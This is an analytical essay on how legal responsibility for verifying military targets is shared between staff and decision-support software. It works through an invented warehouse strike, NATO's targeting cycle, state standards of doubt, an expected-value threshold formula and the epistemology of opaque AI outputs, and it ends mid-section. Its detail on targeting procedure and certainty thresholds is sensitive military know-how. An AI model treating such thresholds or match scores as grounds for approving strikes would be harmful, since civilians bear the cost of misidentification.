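# Human-machine teaming in military targeting: who knows that a strike is lawful

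## How a target is chosen, and who holds which information

Military targeting is the process of choosing what to attack and how to attack it. People now share much of this work with software. This is a form of human-machine teaming, in which people and automated systems each do part of a task and depend on each other's output. For example, an analyst studies images that a program has sorted, a legal adviser reads the analyst's summary, and a commander approves a strike after hearing from the adviser. Each person has part of the case for the strike, and another part is in the software, which raises the question of who knows that the strike is lawful.

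The law of armed conflict requires those who plan or decide on an attack to check beforehand that the law permits them to strike the target, a duty that lawyers call target verification. In a large headquarters, several people or systems split the work of gathering, checking and holding the necessary knowledge, so none of them has all of it. This epistemic division of labour saves time and brings in expertise, but it also allows a gap in one person's information to pass unnoticed to the next.

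In an invented case, a program screens 1,000 buildings during fighting over a town and flags 67 of them as likely weapons stores. One of the 67 is a brick warehouse that shares its east wall with a house where five people live. The program gives the warehouse a match score of 0.92, which measures how closely the building resembles a stored description of a weapons store, not the probability that weapons are inside. In the developer's tests, the program flagged 90 of every 100 real stores and 5 of every 100 buildings that were not stores, but nobody has counted the real stores in this town.

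### The rules an attack must satisfy

Most of the rules governing a strike on the warehouse are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The rule of distinction requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to target only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time, and all other objects are civilian.

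*AJP-3.9*, NATO's 2021 doctrine for joint targeting, lists ammunition depots among the things that will almost always be military targets. The law is therefore easy to apply to a warehouse full of rockets, but it is harder to establish whether the rockets are there and whether they will still be there on the day of the strike. If there is doubt about whether a normally civilian building contributes to military action, attackers must presume that it does not, though states disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption. Even a protected building's status can change with its use. NATO gives the example of a church, which may become a lawful target if the enemy uses it exclusively to store weapons. The church would look the same from above before and after the weapons arrived. A hospital that houses a command post but still treats patients keeps its protected status.

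Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. At this step, the attacker considers the five people in the house next door. But this assessment applies only if the target is a military objective. If the warehouse holds only furniture, a strike on it is unlawful even when the house is empty. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) therefore places verification before any assessment of proportionality.

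Attackers must also take feasible precautions. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances, military and humanitarian. Attackers must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least reduce harm to civilians, and they must call off the strike if it becomes apparent that the warehouse is civilian. As a further precaution, under Article 57(2)(a)(i) of the Protocol, anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch it must "do everything feasible to verify" that the targets are military and that no other provision of the treaty protects them. Customary law binds states outside the treaty to the same rule.

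The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) offered the drafters two wordings, one of which would have obliged attackers to "ensure" that objectives were duly identified as military. The British delegation objected that this implied an unrealistic absolute duty, and the conference chose to require only what was feasible. Lawyers call the result an obligation of conduct. A commander meets it only by making every practicable check, regardless of whether the strike hits an arsenal or a furniture store.

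Sari reports that the British military manual's view now dominates state practice. It extends the duty from commanders-in-chief down to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. Switzerland and Austria had argued at the drafting conference that only the higher levels of command could realistically carry it. A person owes the duty if they have any discretion in how to carry out the attack, so several people in one headquarters can owe it for the same warehouse at the same time.

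### Software that advises and weapons that choose

The program that flagged the warehouse is a decision-support system, software that helps people make decisions about targets but applies no force itself. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that such software can pick out relevant material from a mass of data, forecast events such as an enemy troop movement, or recommend an action. An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. It compares what its sensors detect with a target profile, a stored description of the things it is meant to strike.

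An autonomous weapon that mistakes a tractor for a missile launcher may attack it with no further human input, but if a decision-support system makes the same mistake, someone has to act on it before anyone dies. Blanchard and Bruun add that autonomous weapons operate only when forces execute a mission, whereas decision support can shape the earlier work of setting objectives and drawing up target lists. Writers disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. Some include landmines, but Sari excludes them because a mine reacts to whatever disturbs it and does not choose among possible targets.

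Discussions of military automation also use two phrases for the human's role. A person is "in the loop" when the system cannot apply force until that person acts, and "on the loop" when the system can proceed by itself while the person watches and can stop it. Both phrases describe a person's control over the final step, but they don't describe what that person knows. A commander who must personally approve every strike is in the loop even if the only evidence she has seen is one slide.

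The word "support" may therefore be misleading. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examine how the Israel Defense Forces have reportedly used such systems since October 2023. They argue that the software has become part of the core work of identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that it can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Because their evidence is reported use, it better supports the claim that this can happen than any claim about how often it does. Sari finds that some automated tools inform a decision that remains open, while others may leave the operator little to do except confirm the output.

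### From discovery to positive identification

NATO calls its procedure the joint targeting cycle. When staff know that a target exists and have time to plan, they use deliberate targeting, which takes candidate targets through a series of lists and approvals. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, first approves the broad sets of targets that may be considered, and the commander sets objectives and guidance.

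Work on individual targets begins with discovery, which means locating and identifying things of interest. The alliance's supreme headquarters keeps a database of all entities in its area of intelligence interest, including both potential targets and protected places, so a building may have an entry long before anyone suspects it. Software is well suited to discovery because the task mostly involves correlating large amounts of data. The American Project Maven, for example, applies image recognition to drone video and satellite pictures.

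Analysts then carry out target development. They establish what the object is, where it is, what it does and why it matters, and they collect the intelligence in an electronic target folder. They also consult legal advisers. The warehouse goes onto the Candidate Target List.

In the next step, quality control, intelligence staff check the accuracy of the material in the folder and report to whoever will validate the target. Sari considers this work harder to automate than discovery, because judging a source's credibility usually requires qualitative assessment that is hard to reduce to formal rules. A program can still help by checking whether separate data sets agree.

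Validation is the formal legal check that a target must pass. A board under the commander or a delegate, supported by operations, intelligence and legal staff, considers whether the target serves the commander's objectives, whether the sources are credible, and whether an attack would comply with international law and the rules of engagement, the orders on when units may use force. A target that passes goes on the Joint Target List. A valid target subject to limits, such as a ban on daytime attack, goes on the Restricted Target List. Protected places belong on the No-Strike List.

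Staff next nominate validated targets, putting them forward for a coming period of operations. Specialists work out which weapon would achieve the desired effect and estimate collateral damage, the incidental harm to civilians and their property. The joint force commander then approves the Joint Prioritized Target List, which is a formal order to subordinate commands to engage the targets on it. According to Sari, this is when command takes responsibility for the adequacy of the earlier checks. Some politically or legally sensitive targets also need approval from a higher level.

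The last check, immediately before the strike, is positive identification. The crew or unit carrying out the attack must recognise the target from its observed characteristics, with reasonable certainty that it is a valid military objective. NATO divides positive identification into two components, function and location.

The doctrine prescribes staff duties but does not specify most of the software, so the software entries in the table below assume a headquarters that uses decision support at every stage.

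| Stage | What people typically know | What the system holds | What each lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The commander's priorities and the authorised target sets | Images, signals and locations in bulk, with matches to stored descriptions | People lack time to view most of the data; the system lacks any finding that a match is a military objective |
| Development | How the object seems to function, and its local background | The target folder, with coordinates, pictures and reports | Analysts often lack a view inside; the system lacks whatever nobody has entered |
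| Quality control | Which sources have proved reliable, and where the enemy may be deceiving them | Dates, source labels and cross-checks between data sets | Staff may lack the steps behind a match; the system lacks a sound measure of a source's credibility |
| Validation | The law, the rules of engagement and the commander's aims | The folder and the no-strike entries | The board lacks much of the raw material; the system lacks the legal judgement; both may lack recent information |
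| Nomination | Available weapons and competing priorities | Damage estimates and ranked lists | Planners lack certainty about who will be nearby; the system lacks plans that staff have kept out of it |
| Approval | The purpose and timing of the operation, and the staff's advice | The prioritised list and the status of each target | The commander lacks doubts that summaries left out; the system lacks changes since its last update |
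| Positive identification | What is visible now, and the order to engage | Coordinates, reference pictures and live sensor data | The crew lacks most of the evidence about function; the system lacks a view through the roof |

After a strike, investigators have to reconstruct such a table for one particular day. NATO calls for formal records of the decisions and any advice given, especially during target development and at the commander's approval. Investigators can use those records to establish what a folder contained, but it is harder to establish whether the commander opened it.

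Some targets appear too late for the full procedure, such as a lorry loaded with crates that pulls out of the warehouse. Staff then use dynamic targeting, which follows a compressed sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. A sensor finds the lorry. Operators fix its position, gather what they can about it, and keep it in view so that they do not confuse it with another lorry. In the "target" step they estimate collateral damage and check the rules of engagement, and the person who holds engagement authority approves or refuses the attack. If they approve, the attack goes ahead, and staff then gather and assess the results.

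Validation and command approval, which are separate steps in deliberate targeting, thus merge into one decision, often made within a single cell. Fewer handovers leave fewer points at which information can be lost, and one officer may see nearly all of it. But there is also less information to start with, and American joint doctrine states that staff might not characterise such targets in as much detail as deliberate ones. In close fighting even this sequence can be too slow, and those engaging the enemy then make the choice themselves.

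### The four components of verification

Sari divides verification, which legal texts describe as a single act, into four acts. We can then ask which person or machine performed each one.

The first step is information gathering, in which the attacker collects evidence about the object and its surroundings. For the warehouse, this evidence is the images, the intercepted calls and the program's match. Reliability assessment means testing that evidence, for example by checking whether the pictures are recent and whether the enemy could have staged the deliveries. The American military's law of war manual lists a review of the information's accuracy and reliability first among feasible precautions. Legal characterisation is the judgement that an object, given the facts about it, falls in a category that the law allows forces to attack. Individuation means confirming that the object about to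 be struck is the one staff verified, and not the similar warehouse one street further on.

Only legal characterisation appears expressly in Article 57. Sari derives the other components from the meaning of the word "verify", the drafting history and military manuals. A 1958 draft, for example, required both that objectives be military and that they be "duly identified", which suggests two separate tasks. Other lawyers divide the duty into fewer parts. Ian Henderson, an authority on targeting law, describes two stages, gathering information and assessing it. The finer division is useful when software is involved, because a program may supply a great deal of information while doing nothing to test its reliability.

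Sari then compares the components with the stages of the targeting cycle and finds that no stage performs all of them. Discovery supplies candidates without establishing that any of them is a military objective. Development adds evidence and an early legal view, but the target is still only a candidate. Quality control tests the intelligence but makes no legal judgement. The validation board makes that judgement, but Sari gives two reasons why the duty continues. First, the board judges a target folder, which is a description assembled at headquarters, rather than the building that will be struck. Second, days or weeks may pass between the meeting and the strike. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that ceases to be a military objective once the formation has moved elsewhere. The Danish and Norwegian manuals both state that including a target on an approved list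 does not discharge the duty; staff need sufficiently current intelligence and must keep reassessing the target until the attack. Positive identification is the final step and ties the description to a physical object. In Sari's account, the attacker has fully discharged the duty only after this step.

That last step does not always establish that a target is lawful. Merel Ekelhof, another scholar of targeting law, whom Sari cites, points out that a formal positive identification may sometimes rest on a single intelligence source that does not show this. What the crew can confirm also depends on the target. The lorry is hard to single out because it moves and looks much like other lorries. A crew with good coordinates can easily find the warehouse, but cannot confirm from the air that the weapons are still inside. Function is half of NATO's definition of positive identification, and for a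 closed building that half depends on evidence that other people gathered earlier. The final stage completes the duty only if the earlier findings are still accurate when the crew arrives.

Sari also argues that a machine may carry out parts of verification, including legal characterisation, if it meets the standard the law requires of people. The ICRC rejects this and holds that only humans may determine whether an attack is lawful. The dispute matters mainly for weapons that find their own targets.

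### Who sees what in the case of the warehouse

Suppose now that the warehouse has passed validation and awaits the commander's approval, with the strike planned for two days' time.

The analyst has watched drone video from three nights that shows men carrying long crates from vans through a side door. She has also read the transcript of an intercepted phone call about a delivery in the same street. She knows that the program gave a score of 0.92 and used the same drone video, so its match gives her less independent support than a new source would. The most recent video is four days old, and she has never seen inside the building.

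The legal adviser has a two-page summary with three still pictures. It describes the warehouse as a weapons store, with "high confidence", and mentions the house next door. It omits the score, the developer's test results and the date of the last video. He has confirmed that neither building is on the No-Strike List. He concludes that the warehouse is a military objective, which is correct if the summary describes it accurately. NATO expects legal advisers to make specific requests for intelligence where they need it, so he could ask for the missing information, but nothing in the summary prompts him to do so.

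The commander has one slide, which shows the location, the proposed bomb, an estimate of the harm to the five neighbours and a note that the adviser has no objection. Unlike the other two, she knows that her troops will attack the town on the morning of the strike, and the military advantage of destroying the store depends largely on that plan. She does not know that the video will be six days old by the time of the strike.

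The computer stores the score, the 66 other flags, the test results and every frame of the video. The aircrew will receive coordinates, a photograph of the roof and an order.

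## How certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful

The law requires an attacker to have a reasonable belief, formed after every feasible check, that the target is a military objective. A belief can meet that standard and still be wrong. The commander with her one slide does not know that there are weapons in the warehouse, but the law does not require her to. On the usual view in philosophy, nobody can know something false, so if the law required knowledge, every strike on an empty building would be a breach.

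### The reasonable commander

In 2019, judges of the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals (IRMCT) decided the appeal of Radovan Karadžić, who led the Bosnian Serbs during the war of the 1990s. The IRMCT finishes the cases of the UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, and the judges remarked that no appeal judgment of those tribunals had yet stated the legal test behind the rule of distinction. Their test, given in IRMCT's *Principle of distinction in the law of armed conflicts*, is whether the attackers could reasonably have believed that the target was a legitimate military objective, in their circumstances and with the information available to them. To assess that belief, the judges recommended the standard of a "reasonable commander" in the attackers' position.

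A court therefore assesses the evidence from the attacker's position at the time, without hindsight. But an honest belief is not enough, because a careless commander may honestly believe something that a competent one would have doubted. Sari cites the trial of Pavle Strugar for the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik. A bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls could not justify the attack, and the judges found no credible intelligence about the particular target.

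The Supreme Court of Israel used stronger language in its 2006 *Targeted Killings* judgment, which concerned attacks on civilians suspected of taking a direct part in hostilities. Sari reports that the court required "most thoroughly verified" information about the person's identity and activity and described the burden on the attacking army as heavy, but did not give a probability. The case was about people, not buildings, so its wording does not transfer directly to a warehouse, but the court likewise insisted on evidence about the individual target.

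The standard also covers how the attacker checks the target, since verification is an obligation of conduct. New Zealand's military manual lists what a commander should consider when deciding whether she has checked enough: the reconnaissance and intelligence resources available, how complete and reliable the existing information is, and the risk to her forces in gathering more.

These considerations excuse a patrol under fire from a good deal, but they excuse much less for a commander who has two days before the strike and whose latest video is four days old. If a drone is available tomorrow night and the flight would put nobody at risk, she has not done everything feasible until she has asked for it, even if her existing evidence would persuade most competent officers.

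### The rules on doubt

Two articles of Additional Protocol I deal with doubt directly. Article 50(1) requires attackers to consider a person a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Article 52(3) sets a similar presumption for objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as a place of worship, a house or a school.

Warehouses are not among the examples, and a lawyer could argue that they are not dedicated to civilian purposes in the way that schools are. That argument would probably not help the attacker much. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, consider it self-evident that doubt can also rule out attacks on other objects, especially those that become military objectives only through their use.

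Commentators also disagree about the difference in wording between the two articles. Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision – Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* stresses that the drafters deliberately replaced "presumed" with "considered" in the article on persons. According to Schmitt and Schauss, the drafters did so only to avoid a clash with a separate presumption about prisoners of war. Bothe, Partsch and Solf, who took part in the conference, treat the two words as equivalent in their commentary.

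The drafters left open how much doubt should rule out an attack. They rejected an Australian proposal to presume that a person was a civilian until someone had "otherwise established" the person's status. They also rejected a proposal from Belgium and the United Kingdom to keep the presumption until there were reasonable grounds for supposing that the person was about to commit a hostile act.

Taken literally, both articles would forbid an attack whenever any doubt remained. Schmitt and Schauss reply that states have always attacked some targets despite doubt, and that the drafters did not intend to end this practice. Bothe, Partsch and Solf hold that attackers must at least act honestly on the information they have, not on speculation. Schmitt and Schauss find no opposition to that minimum. The disagreement is over how much more certainty, short of removing all doubt, an attacker needs.

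### The thresholds that states have stated

Sari sets the main positions side by side. Only Norway's converts easily into a number.

| Source | Standard | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC Commentary of 1987 | Even "slight doubt" obliges planners to call for more information | Many lawyers reject it as unrealistic |
| United Kingdom | A person gets the benefit of the doubt only in cases of "substantial doubt" | The rule does not override the duty to protect troops or preserve the military situation |
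| Norway | It must be "more likely than not" that the target is lawful | The rule covers both persons and objects |
| France | "Reasonable certainty" that the target is a valid military objective | Forces must establish it during target analysis and again before engaging |
| Spain | "Reasonable certainty" | Forces judge it on the information available at the time, and doubt calls for more information |
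| United States | A good-faith belief that the available information supports | Some doubt is acceptable, but speculation is not |

The ICRC's sentence is less extreme than its critics suggest. It requires planners to seek more information when they have a slight doubt, but it does not forbid the attack if a slight doubt remains afterwards. Critics object that intelligence in war is rarely complete. When fighters hide among civilians, some slight doubt will almost always remain, so planners would have no clear point at which they could stop seeking information.

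The "substantial doubt" standard seems to let attackers strike with more doubt, but it is hard to say how much more. One officer might call a 30 per cent chance of error substantial while another would not. The British manual adds that the rule on doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect her troops or to preserve the military situation. Schmitt and Schauss infer that how much doubt Britain accepts depends partly on the military circumstances.

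The French wording, "reasonable certainty", sounds stricter than "more likely than not", but it closely resembles the standard of positive identification that American forces adopted in Afghanistan and Iraq. Armies often set such standards as policy. In 2013, for instance, the United States required "near certainty" about the target for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, which was more than it believed the law demanded. Sari agrees with Schmitt and Schauss that such operational standards are poor evidence of what the law requires.

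Until 2023, the Pentagon's law of war manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. The revised manual requires commanders to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* describes this as a legal duty. Attackers may still proceed with "some doubt" if they decide in good faith on the information they have, take feasible steps to verify the target, and follow the other rules that protect civilians.

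The DoD manual requires professional judgement that is reasonable in the circumstances as well as good faith, as Schmitt points out in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a post on Articles of War, a law site at West Point. Sincerity alone is therefore not enough, which brings the American standard close to the *Karadžić* test.

Not everyone welcomed the change. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision – The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, recall an objection from the earlier manual that a presumption could encourage defenders to mix with civilians and exploit attackers' hesitation, putting more civilians at risk. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) argues that the change could endanger both civilians and soldiers. Schmitt accepts that the word "presumption" may make some troops too cautious and relies on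 training to prevent this.

The presumption settles less about the warehouse than either side implies. It requires the commander to have positive information indicating weapons before she may attack. The analyst's video of men carrying crates is such information, but the manual does not specify how strongly the information must indicate weapons.

### A threshold that moves with the stakes

Several lawyers think it is a mistake to look for one fixed level of certainty. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities gives this view some support. It states that the standard of doubt must reflect the certainty reasonably achievable in the circumstances. The decision-maker has to consider the intelligence available, the urgency of the situation, and the harm a wrong decision would probably cause to her own forces or to protected people and objects.

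Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor, proposes a scale of certainty borrowed from the constitutional law of police searches. As Schmitt and Schauss describe it, "reasonable suspicion" would suffice for enemy troops and equipment, while a building normally used by civilians would require "probable cause". An attack on a civilian suspected of taking part in the fighting would require a preponderance of the evidence, and an attack on an unconventional target far from active hostilities would require something like clear and convincing proof.

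Schmitt and Schauss describe a minimum standard set by Adil Haque, a legal scholar who draws on moral philosophy. The evidence that a person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that they are protected, and it must be strong enough to justify forming a belief rather than suspending judgement. Above that minimum, the required certainty depends on what would happen if the attacker held fire.

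Haque gives the example of a soldier who sees three armed men. If they are not threatening anyone at the moment, he should attack only if he is reasonably convinced that they are insurgents. If they seem about to attack a similar number of people, reasonable confidence is enough. If they seem about to attack a substantially larger number, he may act on a reasonable belief, the lowest grade of certainty. Haque argues that killing an innocent person is morally worse than failing to stop a dangerous one, so the required certainty rises quickly as the target becomes less important.

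Schmitt and Schauss also want the required level of certainty to vary, but they object to importing moral principles from outside the law. They rely on the balance between military necessity and humanity, which they find throughout the law of armed conflict. They argue that an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. They support this mainly by analogy with proportionality, under which a large military advantage can justify more incidental harm to civilians than a small one.

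One weakness of the analogy is that proportionality allows some harm to people near a lawful target but has never allowed anyone to direct an attack at civilians, however large the gain. A defender of the moving threshold can answer that an attacker who believes the target is lawful is not directing an attack at civilians. Every standard short of certainty allows some mistaken strikes, and it seems perverse to allow as many for a minor target as for a vital one.

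A more practical worry is that the person estimating the target's value is the attacker, who already has reasons to want the attack. Delegates objected to the proportionality rule on similar grounds in the 1970s. They said that it compared things with no common measure, and that an attacker could always claim enough military advantage to justify the harm. Schmitt and Schauss call those concerns fair, and the same concerns apply to their own proposal. Modirzadeh (2025) describes a wider trend in legal work on large-scale combat, which favours institutional discretion and operational speed over outside scrutiny. A standard that loosens whenever a commander rates a target highly would be easy to use that way.

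The evidence nevertheless better supports the moving threshold as a description of the law. The British caveats, the ICRC's guidance and the revised American manual all make the acceptable doubt depend on circumstances, and the American manual expressly includes the risk to civilians from an error and the expected military advantage. Sari likewise concludes that the required certainty varies with the military advantage and the risk of misidentification. None of this shows that the threshold can fall without limit, which Haque's minimum would prevent.

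### The threshold as a formula

Schmitt and Schauss express their balance mathematically. The value of the desired effect multiplied by the probability of achieving it must exceed the value of the unintended harm multiplied by the probability of causing it. They break down both probabilities. To achieve the effect, the attackers must have identified the target correctly, the weapon must destroy it, and its destruction must produce the result they want. The unintended harm occurs if they have misidentified the target and the weapon destroys it.

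A simpler version follows if we assume that the bomb is equally likely to destroy the building whatever is inside. That probability then appears on both sides and cancels out. Let p be the probability that the target is lawful, B the value of a lawful strike, allowing for the chance that destroying the target achieves little, and H the harm of a mistaken one. An attacker who wants to do more good than harm on average should strike only if

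p·B > (1 − p)·H

Adding p·H to both sides gives p·(H + B) > H, and therefore

p > H/(H + B)

If a mistaken strike would do nine times as much harm as a lawful one would do good, then H = 9B and the threshold is 9B/10B, or 0.9. If the harm and the good are equal, the threshold is 0.5. Norway's "more likely than not" standard therefore fits the formula only for someone who thinks destroying a civilian building by mistake is as bad as destroying a real weapons store is good. Anyone who considers the mistake worse needs a higher threshold.

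No treaty contains this formula. Schmitt and Schauss present their own, more detailed version as a way of thinking about uncertainty, warn against applying it mechanically, and decline to say where the threshold lies. The program's match score of 0.92 is not an estimate of p, so nobody should order the strike just because the score exceeds the threshold of 0.9. Someone has to estimate p from all the evidence.

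The formula also sets no minimum level of certainty. If the suspected store is so important that B is four times H, the threshold falls to 0.2, and the formula would permit a strike on a building that is four times as likely to be civilian as military. This is hard to reconcile with the rules on doubt. It also conflicts with a position Schmitt himself took in 2016, when he, Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman urged the Pentagon to recognise a presumption of civilian status wherever the preponderance of the evidence supports that status. So if a commander uses the formula at all, she needs a separate minimum that the value of the target cannot lower.

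The formula also leaves out the five people next door to the warehouse, who would be in danger whether or not it holds weapons. The law deals with them separately, under proportionality. Nor does the formula account for the quality of the evidence behind p. It treats an estimate of 0.9 from one informant the same as one from several independent sources, although new information could easily overturn the first. Finally, it considers each strike in isolation. If a headquarters carries out 100 strikes, each with a probability of exactly 0.9 that the target is lawful, it should expect about ten of them to hit unlawful targets.

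The most serious omission is the option of waiting. Take H = 9B again and suppose that p is 0.95, which is above the threshold. Striking now is worth 0.95B − 0.05 × 9B = 0.5B on average. If one more drone flight would settle whether the weapons are there, the commander could wait and strike only if they were. Her expected result would then be 0.95B, so the flight is worth up to 0.45B, nearly as much as striking at once.

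A real flight would provide less certainty than that, and the enemy may move or fire the weapons during the delay. But a commander who has passed the threshold still has a strong reason to keep checking whenever a check takes little time and effort. The duty to do everything feasible accounts for this reason, which the formula leaves out.

### Justified by the evidence or by the facts

An act can be justified by the evidence available to the person who does it, or by the facts. The two usually agree, but a strike can be justified by either one without the other.

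Suppose that the staff make every feasible check and the evidence is strong, but the bomb destroys a warehouse full of furniture because an analyst misread what the crates contained. The strike hit a civilian object, which nobody may lawfully make a target. But the evidence justified the strike, so the attackers did not breach the duty of verification. Now suppose that the commander orders the strike on a hunch, without looking at the evidence, and the warehouse turns out to be full of rockets. The target was lawful, but she still breached the duty. Criminal guilt is a separate question because it also depends on intent.

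The definition of a military objective concerns the facts, and the *Karadžić* test concerns the evidence. Lawyers need both because the definition specifies what the attacker's belief must be about, and a court uses the test to decide whether she was entitled to hold it. She loses that entitlement if new evidence undermines the belief, for example if the aircrew sees families carrying sofas out of the target building's side door.

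In a headquarters it is less obvious whose evidence counts. Suppose an analyst knows that her latest video of a target is four days old, but the slide shown to the commander doesn't mention this. Based on the slide alone, the commander's belief that the target is lawful looks better supported than the analyst's. If courts considered only what each person had seen, staff could make a strike easier to justify by leaving doubts out of the briefing.

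The declaration the United Kingdom made when it ratified the Protocol offers some protection against this. According to Sari, under it those responsible for attacks decide on the basis of information from all sources "reasonably available" to them at the time. The commander could have learned the video's date by asking one question, so it was reasonably available to her even though nobody put it on the slide.

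### Whether software raises the standard

If a commander must consult only information that is reasonably available, then software that makes information easier to find should increase what she must consult. Existing law supports this, because it compares her with a reasonable commander in the same position, including the same equipment. Sari also cites the committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, which concluded that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct her forces to use the available technical means to identify targets. A program that can display the age of every source in a folder within seconds is one such means. A platoon without the program has no comparable duty.

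But not everything the computer stores is reasonably available, because nobody could review all of it in two days while also running an operation. Availability depends on whether a person can find the information, understand it and act on it in time. The date of the video, the match score and the developer's test results easily meet that standard. A single frame from the second night, showing a stack of chairs through a van's open door, may not. If a search tool could have found that frame on request, though, the failure to search is harder to defend.

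Software may also make the standard more explicit. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, observes that the reasonable commander standard is relatively subjective and leaves commanders considerable room for judgement, whereas AI systems need precise parameters. He argues that using these systems will gradually make the law of targeting more objective. For example, someone has to set the score at which the program flags a building, and an investigator can later read that setting and ask who chose it. But the setting is not the legal threshold, because it is the same for every building the program screens, while the certainty the law requires probably varies with the stakes.

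A military can add software without having more information available. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (The Intercept, July 2026) reported on an unreleased Pentagon document about the department's centre for protecting civilians. The centre had cut most of its staff and scrapped a records database while it developed an AI assistant to speed up its work. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (ProPublica, 2026) describes a memo in which US Central Command warned, before the cuts, that losing its 16 civilian-harm specialists would increase the risk of misidentifying targets.

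A court applying the reasonable-commander test would probably not blame a commander for failing to consult a database that her government has deleted. However, Kimberley Trapp, an international lawyer whom Sari cites, argues that states have a standing obligation to develop the means of gathering the information they need, as far as their resources allow. If she is right, a state can breach the law by leaving its commanders poorly informed, even when each of them acts reasonably on the information available.

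## When a person can be said to know what a machine reports

The commander's belief about the warehouse depends on work she has not seen. The analyst did part of it, and a program did the rest in steps that neither of them could describe. The law lets her act on a reasonable belief, but it does not explain how a belief can be reasonable when the person who holds it has so little of the evidence. Philosophers disagree about how it can be, and their accounts lead to different conclusions about whether her belief about the warehouse is reasonable.

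On the traditional account, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and the belief is justified. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, applies this to a combatant who must decide whether someone is a civilian. In one of her cases, the combatant sees aid workers from Médecins Sans Frontières helping a man and concludes that he is a civilian. The conclusion is true, but the organisation also treats wounded fighters, so the combatant is right by luck and does not know that the man is a civilian.

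Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a justified belief can be true by luck. Devitt adapts his point to a soldier in a tank aiming at a building. Her data feed, which has been accurate in the past, shows people walking in front of the building. In fact, the enemy has hacked the feed and added fake human figures to stop her from firing. By coincidence, real civilians are also walking there. Her belief that civilians are there is true and justified, but most philosophers would deny that she knows it.

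The same could happen at the warehouse if the crates on the video held chairs but a different group had hidden rockets in the cellar a month earlier. The commander's belief that the target was lawful would then be true and reasonable, but she would not know it. Devitt explains the tank case with Robert Nozick's idea that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. If the cellar had been empty, the analyst would have seen the same crates and the commander would still have believed the target was lawful. Staff can apply this test by asking whether a report would have looked different if the building had held only furniture.

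### Being able to give the reasons

Many people think that a belief is justified only if the believer can give her reasons for it. This view suits the law of targeting, since a commander may have to explain a strike to an investigator. *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?*, a 2026 opinion article in Responsible Statecraft, treats the law itself as assuming that whoever attacks must be able to state the facts that made the target seem lawful. It says that an officer who approves a machine's recommendation verifies nothing, because he cannot inspect the recommendation's premises.

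Philosophers call this difficulty epistemic opacity. In 2009, Paul Humphreys defined a process as opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know, at that time, every element of it that bears on whether to believe its result. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) distinguishes access to the steps of a process from the ability to survey them. A person lacks access if, for example, the computer discards each step as it goes. Even with every step in front of her, she may be unable to check them all in the time available. An engineer who understands a processor's circuits can follow a program that prints two words on a screen, so that program is not opaque to her.

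Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque if a person, by nature, could never know all of it. Durán and Formanek interpret this as a limit set by finite time and mental ability, and they accept that most scientific computation exceeds it.

If the program that flagged the warehouse is a large neural network, whose many numerical settings come from training on examples, one can argue that nobody is justified in believing what it reports. The argument is that a person is justified in believing a result only if she can give the steps that support it, and no human being can survey the steps behind the score of 0.92.

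The first premise is too demanding, because people often cannot meet it either. French, in *War and Technology*, retells an incident from Somalia in 1992. Michael Campbell, a US Marine colonel, had orders to destroy three enemy tanks, and their turrets were turning towards his troops. His subordinates urged him to fire, but he refused, and French can only guess why. Then children climbed out of the hatches. They had been playing in the tanks, which the enemy had abandoned overnight. Campbell's judgement was good whether or not he could have explained it. But he used it to hold fire, which requires no proof that a target is unlawful. A commander who struck the warehouse and could tell an investigator only that he had felt it was full of rockets would be in a much weaker position.

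A defender of reason-giving can adopt a weaker requirement, under which the commander needs reasons for trusting the program's result but does not need to know the steps that produced it. She also need not rely on that result alone. The officer in the Responsible Statecraft article has only the machine's output, but the analyst has watched three nights of video and read a transcript, and she can state what she saw and why it suggests weapons.

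Looking inside a program is still useful because it can show that the program has a good record for a bad reason. French describes an experiment by Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, who deliberately trained a bad program to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the program answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The experimenters showed the results to graduate students who had studied machine learning, and French thinks far too many of them trusted the program until they learned what it was responding to. The warehouse program could similarly be detecting sandbags, if soldiers had put them outside most of the stores in the training images.

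### Reliable processes that nobody can follow

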